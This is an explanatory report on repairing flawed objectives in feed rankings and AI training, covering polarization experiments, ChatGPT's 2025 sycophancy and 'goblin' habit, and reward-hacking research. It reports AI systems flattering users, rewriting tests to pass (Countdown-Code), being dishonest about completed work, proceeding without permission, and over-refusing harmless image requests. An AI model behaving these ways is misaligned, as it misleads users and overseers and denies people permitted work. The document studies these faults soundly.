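A shorter experiment tested a more targeted change to the ranking. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the election. They built on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking posts.

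A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for seven days, moving hostile posts far down for one group and inserting extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

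Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed participants' emotions within the feed, and found that demotion reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4. These effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

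The demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the insertion raised it by 23%, yet the two shifts in feeling were about the same size. The intervals are wide, so the similarity could be due to chance. The inserted posts may also have had more effect because they matched the participant's politics and appeared where people would see them. Either way, the number of posts a repair removes or adds is a poor predictor of its effect.

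Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two points with about three years of change in the American population. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the change in the gap between ratings of the two parties.

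The participants differed too. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, told them to use X every day in a browser, and recorded an average of 44 minutes a day. They surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, so they could not tell whether the change lasted. Stray and colleagues tested a weaker treatment but measured attitudes after three to four months of it, when the novelty should have worn off. Together, the experiments suggest that a ranking that demotes hostile posts can reduce polarization a little, unlike the changes that Meta and academics tested in 2020.

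Turning engagement ranking off does not have the same effect. Bocconi University describes an experiment that switched X users between the ranked feed and a chronological one. After seven weeks, people newly switched to the ranked feed had shifted toward Republican positions on some issues, but their affective polarization had not changed. Turning the ranking off for people who already used it had no comparable political effects. Removing an objective may therefore not undo its effects.

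### Three rankings on Bluesky

*Paper Skygest* notes that outsiders using a browser extension can move posts down more easily than up, because they can't access all of the platform's posts. Custom feeds on Bluesky avoid this problem. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, that used such feeds to compare three complete rankings.

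The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans active on Bluesky and randomly gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed imitated the engagement rankings of X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

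Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. The diversified feed showed people fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed did, made their estimates more accurate, and was more enjoyable after the election.

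This experiment is better evidence of the effects of changing the objective than the browser experiments are. But it has no arm that keeps the engagement ranking and adds a counterweight, so it cannot compare the two repairs. The reported results are about what people saw and how hostile they thought others were, not how they felt about the other party. Other limitations are that Bluesky's users lean left and that the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one.

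A ranking that favours constructive posts can also give people a false impression of what others post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. A bridging algorithm reduced the moralized and emotional political posts that an engagement ranking had amplified, but it led people to underestimate how common some of those posts were. The diversified feed on Bluesky did not distort people's estimates in this way for the norms the researchers measured, so the details of the ranking probably matter.

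### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

Stray and colleagues expect a platform to get larger effects than they did. One of their reasons, that a platform could also change feeds on phones, seems sound. The other two depend on how people respond when everyone's feed changes.

They argue that less polarized people share less polarizing material, which would improve other people's feeds. The evidence for this is mixed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people wrote less toxic posts when an extension hid toxic posts from them. On Bluesky, Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared compared with the other feeds. Eight weeks may be too short for changes in sharing to spread from one person's feed to another's, but the experiment gives no sign of a strong effect of this kind.

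The argument from creators' incentives is more promising. Politicians, journalists and influencers want an audience, so if constructive posts rank higher, they have a reason to write more of them. The trial could not test this because it changed only a few thousand feeds, too few for a politician to notice that insults ranked lower. Facebook's 2018 change drew publishers and parties toward outrage, which shows that ranking can influence what they post. A different ranking could draw them toward constructive posts instead.

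But creators adapt to whatever the formula measures, which may not be what its designers wanted. The reordering arms originally included a classifier for nuance, but the team removed it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. If a whole platform had used that classifier in its ranking, creators would have learned to write longer posts. Rewarding personal stories could likewise encourage people to invent them. Adaptation could therefore have a much larger effect than the one in the experiment, or it could cancel some of that effect. We can't determine which from Piccardi's and Stray's results.

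Add News gave creators much less reason to adapt, because its slots went to 95 approved outlets and anyone not on the list would still succeed by winning engagement. If creators do respond as Stray and colleagues hope, the two repairs could affect a whole platform quite differently, despite their similar results in the trial.

Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for recommending posts on Bluesky and related apps. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it will let users choose or create feeds based on these ideas. Such feeds could work on phones and select from far more than 50 posts. Creators would still have little reason to adapt unless a large share of their audience chose the new feeds.

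## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins: changed rewards and added instructions

A feed's owner can change a weight and reorder everyone's posts within hours. A chatbot's owner can change its standing instructions just as fast, but a new reward has no effect until the company trains a model with it. This delay shaped how OpenAI repaired two faults that it has explained publicly. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced both faults to rewards used in training and repaired both partly by adding an instruction.

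### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version praised people too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval, often by exploiting the quirks of human raters instead of improving the answers.

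OpenAI published two accounts of the flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, from 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

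A company can weaken a reward signal by giving weight to others, because only the relative weights matter. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Three teams each propose moving a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to another signal, which scores the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. With any one of these changes, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.76 to 0.58. With all three, the primary signal keeps only two-fifths of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. OpenAI has not said how many of its changes acted through the reward, but it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each part of this update had looked beneficial on its own.

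Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, since the new reward signal also measured approval.

### Instruction, rollback, retraining

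By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a stopgap for a day or two, and neither account gives a figure for how much it helped.

The rollback changed the objective without any new training, because OpenAI still had a model it had trained before adding the thumbs signal. A rollback is probably the best repair when it is possible, because it removes the cause along with the symptom, though it also removes whatever was good in the update. But it requires an earlier version without the fault, and OpenAI had none to return to when the goblins appeared in several models in a row.

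OpenAI also planned slower repairs. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from flattery. It also promised to test for flattery before launch and to let bad behaviour block a release even when trial users liked the model.

OpenAI has since blocked at least one release over behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company dropped a model planned for October 2026. The model was not always honest about what it had done for users, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults concern how the model acted as an agent, so the case shows that the promise had some effect but not that OpenAI would cancel a model for being too flattering.

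OpenAI also has a new way to test models before release, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The new model writes a new final answer to past conversations, and software labels the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated rates of bad behaviour in ChatGPT typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.5. This method could reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for, provided someone looks through the answers. It may be worse at detecting flattery that builds up during a conversation, because the old model wrote all the earlier answers.

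### Flattery in later models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5, tested in the ordinary chat interface, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5, accessed through the developer interface, with another team's August results, and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed. The comparison used only 14 prompts, but it is a reason not to treat any single measurement as a lasting property of a model.

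In a much broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no progress over time. Each message described a decision and the option the user was leaning toward. Every model gave more arguments for that option than against it. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by an insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year. This mild flattery differs from the praise and encouragement that caused trouble in April 2025, so both studies can be right.

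Improvement can also reverse between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 models an average sycophancy score of 1.43, Gemini 2.5 models 1.83 and Gemini 3.0 models 1.48. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically significant, and 3.0 did not differ significantly from 2.0.

Flattery may persist partly because the reward is only one of its sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it after each stage of training in three families of open models (SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3). Two forms, excessive validation of the user and reluctance to give direct advice, rose sharply in every family during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A third form, accepting the assumptions in a user's question, was already present after pretraining. Training on people's preferences was not the main cause of any form measured. OpenAI's explanation of the sudden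 change in April 2025 may still be correct, since a new reward can add flattery to a model that already has some. But removing that reward would return the model to its earlier level, which was probably well above zero.

The harm done by this remaining flattery is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because its answers also contained useful information. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of this benefit, but did not make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Participants also found the more flattering version slightly less useful. That fits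 poorly with the approval OpenAI saw in its trial, although decisions about investments and donations are quite different from conversations with someone who is angry or in distress.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

The second fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", was harmless. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first noticed it after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When OpenAI investigated users' complaints that the model was too familiar, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this alarming until use of the words rose further with GPT-5.4.

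ChatGPT then let users choose among several personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that instructed it to be a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These figures imply that mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all others.

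The prompt could explain some of this, but it did not mention goblins. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI took answers from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. This figure measures how consistent the preference was, and OpenAI has not published how large it was. Even a small preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each round made a goblin 10% more likely, a habit found in 2% of Nerdy answers would appear in about 13% after 20 rounds.

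The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. If mentions tripled from 2% to 6% under Nerdy, they would also roughly triple elsewhere, perhaps from 0.03% to 0.09%. The second increase is tiny for any one user, but it applies across the other 97.5% of responses.

OpenAI attributes the later growth to a loop between two stages of training. The reward makes the model more likely to write playful answers with creatures in them. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to mention goblins about as often as they appear in those examples. Reinforcement learning can then start from this higher rate, and the answers it produces may become new examples.

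Once the training examples contain creatures, the habit no longer depends on the reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) built a dataset to instil the habit deliberately through fine-tuning examples alone. The researchers told a small model to play a nerdy mentor who always includes a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. One answer offers ancient goblin wisdom in response to a question about the time in Perth. OpenAI had accidentally put similar examples into its own data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The company also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

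### Why the goblins returned in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly, but it did not retrain the model, so the drop does not prove that OpenAI had removed the cause. If all Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds with no change in what the model had learned.

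OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet this model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did after the company retired that personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained the habit. Removing a reward stops it from reinforcing a behavior further, but the behavior can persist in the trained model and in any data that the model has generated.

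The evidence for this is good but not perfect, because OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning used the Nerdy reward before someone removed it. If it did, some of the new rise came directly from the reward and only the rest from inherited data. Either way, the company needed two changes to its training. It removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, which would otherwise have kept producing examples containing creature words, and it filtered out the examples already in the data, which changing the reward would not have removed. Another option would have been to add a penalty for such words to the reward.

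Goblins should be easier to filter out of training data than flattery, because searching for the word finds nearly every example, while an answer can flatter someone without using any particular word. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, point to two other studies in which training on carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. They conclude that no one has yet established a way to repair sycophancy at the training stage.

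OpenAI's published counts of creature words stop at GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, includes no test of verbal habits or flattery. Later models were trained with the changed reward and filtered data, so they should mention goblins less often, but OpenAI has not released figures that would confirm this.

### The instruction not to mention goblins

The training changes came too late to help GPT-5.5. When employees tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed its references to goblins, and the company added an instruction against them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extended the ban to all other animals and creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

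This is a pure counterweight, because the model keeps its tendency to mention goblins. The habit should therefore return wherever the instruction is missing. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee had posted chat logs from agents that ran on GPT-5.5 outside Codex, and at least one of them had used the word "goblin" several times in a single day. For anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free", OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines about goblins from the instructions and starts Codex without them.

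These are anecdotes, since OpenAI has not published how often the model mentions goblins with and without the instruction, but they fit the company's account of how the model learned the habit. A repair that works only in one product may be good enough for a verbal tic. That limitation would be a serious weakness if the habit were dangerous, because developers who build on the same model write their own instructions and may not know they need this one.

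### How well instructions work

Researchers have tested instructions against flattery much more carefully than instructions against goblins. The results depend heavily on the wording and the task. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) added a short instruction not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction reduced sycophancy in some models, had little effect on most and increased it in a few. However, the test allowed only a one-word answer, so the models could not explain a disagreement. *BrokenMath* (2025) is a benchmark of false mathematical statements that models are told to prove. Telling the small model Qwen3-4B to check each problem before solving it reduced its rate of sycophantic answers from 55.5% to 43.7%.

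Longer instructions have worked better on recent models. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a language model plays a user who pressures a chatbot over five messages. Of these, 390 tested whether the chatbot gives in to the user or flatters them without good reason, and 110 tested whether it acknowledges what the user has shared about their feelings and circumstances. Another language model judged the conversations and agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

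With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the flattery scenarios. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers preferred scenarios that one model had already failed. Nearly all failures came after the chatbot's first reply, and the most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user simply insisted.

The researchers then tried a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first, and a second that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each of two models failed. "Coldness" covers replies that ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

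| Model and prompt | Flattery | Coldness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy prompt | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2 | at most 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy prompt | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 |

The accuracy prompt reduced flattery in all eight models, so instructions can be a strong counterweight. It also made all eight colder, and about half of the new failures were severe. A company that measured only flattery would have considered the prompt a clear success. The second prompt avoided the coldness but removed less flattery. Its results are also somewhat too favorable, because Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted its wording by hand to do well on the same rules they used for scoring.

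Google had a public failure of this kind in February 2024, when it tried to offset a known bias in AI-generated images. It wanted the Gemini app to show people of various ethnicities when users asked for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app had apparently refused to draw white people. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, attributed the refusals to a second error: the model had become far more cautious than intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Google paused all images of people about three weeks after the feature's launch.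 Raghavan does not say whether the tuning was done through training or added instructions, but the error is easy to make with either.

OpenAI's goblin instruction avoids this error by making an exception for relevant creatures, so someone writing a fantasy story in Codex can still include a goblin. Exceptions are harder to write for flattery, because the same sentence of praise can be deserved in one conversation but not in another.

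Instructions remain useful even when a company can retrain its models. OpenAI keeps its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so that it can update them quickly if a problem appears. Some earlier models also needed extra cautionary prompts to stop them from overwriting users' changes to files, but OpenAI trained this caution into GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the largest version of GPT-5.6 avoided overwriting in 83% of tests, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models completed the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of tests. Training therefore replaced the instruction with little or no loss of performance, and developers who use the new model no longer have to remember to include it.

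## Reward hacking: penalties in the reward and new data for the reward model

OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward only after the habit had spread through several models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits while training was still running. They tried both repairs on the same fault, reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing its task any better. In one experiment they changed the reward as the model learned from it. In another they kept the training procedure and gave the reward model new examples.

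### Why the score can rise while quality falls

A program can check a maths answer, but not whether a counsellor's reply was kind or a story was moving. For tasks like these, developers rely on a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

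If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to earn high scores.

A reward model learns from a limited sample of replies that people compared. If the replies people preferred happened to open with a friendly "Okay" slightly more often, the model may score replies with that word slightly higher. This hardly matters while few replies use the word. But training pushes the policy toward anything that raises the score, so its replies become less and less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this shift a key trigger of reward hacking.

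Baldo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on two tasks for 200 steps each. In the first, it played a counsellor and wrote the next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the reply. In the second, it wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories scored them. Two separate benchmarks estimated the real quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

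On both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose at first and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, so the problem is visible only across many replies. The habits also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the story prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

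The researchers also let the counsellor talk with a simulated patient for several turns, so that the reward model could take earlier replies into account. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

### Penalties written during training

For the first repair, Baldo and colleagues subtracted penalties from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A large language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties during training. Every five steps, it read 32 recent replies with their scores, looked for bad habits among those that scored above average for their prompt, and could add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checked every new reply against the whole list, and penalties that the policy no longer triggered dropped off. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, for faults such as asking several questions at once, and the story run produced 15.

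In one published example, a patient says that all they can do about stress is pray. The model trained on the reward model alone answers "Okay, I hear you", goes over the patient's worries, and ends by offering to change the subject or stay on it. Suppose the reward model gives this reply an invented score of 1.8, and the checking model finds a filler opening, an elaborate restatement and a menu of options. With a penalty of 0.5 per fault, the reward is 1.8 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. The model trained with penalties asks the patient what they are praying for. If this reply scores only 1.0, also an invented number, but triggers no penalties, its reward is 1.0.

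Training compares each reply with the average reward for its prompt, taken over 16 replies in the experiment. With only these two replies, the average without penalties would be 1.4, and training would favour the first reply. The penalties would lower the average to 0.65, and training would favour the second. With a single penalty, the first reply would still score higher, at 1.3, which may be why the most common habits became much rarer but never disappeared.

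The table shows the benchmark scores. "End" is the average over the last 50 steps.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties prevented the decline and also raised the best score on both tasks. The reward model, however, gave higher scores to the worse policies. At the end of training, it gave the counsellor trained without penalties an average of 1.00 and the one trained with them 0.92.

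About half of the final counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. The model scored 3.66 on it with penalties and 2.52 without, as expected, since many of the penalties targeted formulaic replies. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the model had learned more than to drop a few phrases.

GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmark, so it might have scored a policy trained on its own penalties too highly. But when two other language models rated the same conversations, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. Psychologists or patients might still rate the conversations differently from all three models.

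The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until the list included a penalty explicitly covering that habit.

### New pairs for the reward model

Better examples might correct a reward model that has learned to score the wrong things highly. The penalties had given Baldo and colleagues a list of faults and thousands of replies that showed them. They used these to build new pairs of replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

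The new pairs are a counterweight for the reward model, because the loss function it minimizes stays the same. They also change the policy's objective indirectly, because the policy maximizes the retrained model's score. The new pairs made up a third of the data, so by the earlier formula for mixtures they acted like an extra term with half the weight of the loss on the old pairs.

The benchmark score of the policy trained on the new reward model again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Baldo and colleagues do not report whether the decline came later or was smaller than with the original reward model, so the new pairs may have helped somewhat. Adding evolving penalties to the new reward model again gave better results than using it alone.

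GLM 5.2 found 15 faults in the new run, and at least six closely resemble the old ones: two concern asking several questions at once, two restating the patient's words, one offering a menu of answers and one lecturing on clinical reasons. The researchers describe the new faults as mostly different from the earlier ones, which is only loosely true. The new pairs failed to remove some of the habits they targeted.

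Other faults were new, including overly short replies such as "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate short ones. However, the lists do not show how common each fault was, and even two runs with the same reward model might produce somewhat different lists.

The researchers used the original reward model to choose the preferred replies, so any bias that GLM 5.2 had not yet detected could pass into the new data. This may have contributed to the failure.

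The new reward model agreed with people's choices on 78.61% of test pairs, compared with 78.48% for the old one. The new pairs may still have taught it something, because a test set of ordinary replies contains few of the strange ones that a policy discovers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can show whether a repair removed a fault or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on the repaired reward and check for other faults as well as the original one. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed was reported with enough evidence to show that it worked.

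### One-off and continuous repairs

The comparison gave the penalties an important advantage, because GLM 5.2 could respond to a new habit within a few steps, while the retrained reward model stayed fixed for the whole run. To separate the effect of the kind of repair from the effect of its timing, researchers would also need to test a fixed penalty and a reward model that they keep retraining. Baldo and colleagues tested neither, but other experiments come close.

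Lamparth and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on length. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that, at the strongest setting, fell by 8 points for every 100 tokens. Replies shortened from 204 tokens to 170 on average, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop. A ten-token caveat lowered the reward by 0.8 points, so the penalty favored replies without caveats. A one-off change to the reward can thus replace one fault with another, as the one-off addition of data seems to have done.

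Repeatedly retraining the reward model has worked better. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with small models. In each round of the most successful version, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model rated the answers in place of humans. They trained a new reward model on all the pairs collected so far, then restarted the policy from its original state. After one round, heavy optimization drove the policy's true score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little reward hacking remained.

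When Wolf and colleagues let each policy continue from the previous one instead of starting fresh, it often failed to recover from earlier hacking. Retraining a reward model may therefore require repeating the policy's training too, whereas evolving penalties work within a single run.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in reward models before a policy could exploit them. They trained a separate model to write replies that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Among the leading reward models they attacked, one gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to replies without punctuation.

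The team then added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary reply was preferred to an attack, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, which is another reason not to judge a repair by test accuracy. Bukharin and colleagues also found that adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. Baldo and colleagues added about fifteen times as many, all aimed at 20 known habits. A smaller or more varied set might have worked better.

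Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on corrupted copies of replies, made by swapping characters, replacing words or inserting unrelated sentences. An extra term in the loss penalized the reward model whenever it scored a corrupted copy above the original, so the repair used both new data and a changed objective for the reward model. A language model compared the resulting policies and rated those trained on the repaired reward models better in about 46% of cases and those trained on the ordinary ones better in 39% to 43%, with ties making up the rest. The improvement was modest but statistically significant. The repair was complete before the policy's training began, so a one-off repair can help even if it doesn't end reward hacking.

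Two studies from September 2026 support continuous updates to the reward model. One of them, *CoRe* (2026), studied video generators. The gap between the average scores of generated and real videos grew throughout training when the reward model was fixed. The gap stayed near zero when the researchers updated the reward model 5 to 10 times for each update of the generator. The gap is a difference in scores and doesn't measure how good the videos looked.

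*EvoRS* (2026) reports that revising the reward system during training kept reward-hacking patterns in writing at a lower level than rival methods did. The researchers hid the categories used to count these patterns from the system's designer, so the designer could not target them. On a separate benchmark, one rival method lowered a small model's score from 64.5 to 62.0, while the revised reward system raised it to 66.4.

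According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, continuous updating may lead the reward model and the policy to settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt only to each other. Fresh human judgments could prevent this, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 provided a cheaper outside assessment, though it would miss any fault that it did not recognize as one.

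Researchers can also edit a reward model without retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method that uses a few matched examples to find the internal features linked to known hacks, then removes their influence from the final score. Across eight reward models, the method improved resistance to hacking more than fine-tuning did. However, the comparison used a fixed set of 1,203 matched pairs. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, such a test cannot rule out that a policy would find another way to exploit the reward model.

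These experiments suggest that the timing of a repair matters at least as much as its kind. The failure of the 15,000 pairs is good evidence against correcting a reward model once and then optimizing against it for a long time, but weak evidence against using data to correct the model at all.

### Countdown-Code: removing the bad examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared reward penalties with removing bad examples from the policy's training data. This differs from adding good examples to a reward model's training data.

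In their task, a model must use arithmetic to combine some numbers into a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything or change the target to a number it can reach. The reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often a model cheats.

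The researchers first fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, then trained them with reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the answers, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning without these examples, but when it was fine-tuned on them first, it ended up cheating in 96% of its answers.

A counterweight of about 80 honest examples for every bad one did not protect the model. In another test with 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whether 5%, 10% or 20% of them were bad, and a smaller share only delayed the cheating. Two other small models cheated less when the share was 5%, but still did so in roughly 19% and 40% of their answers.

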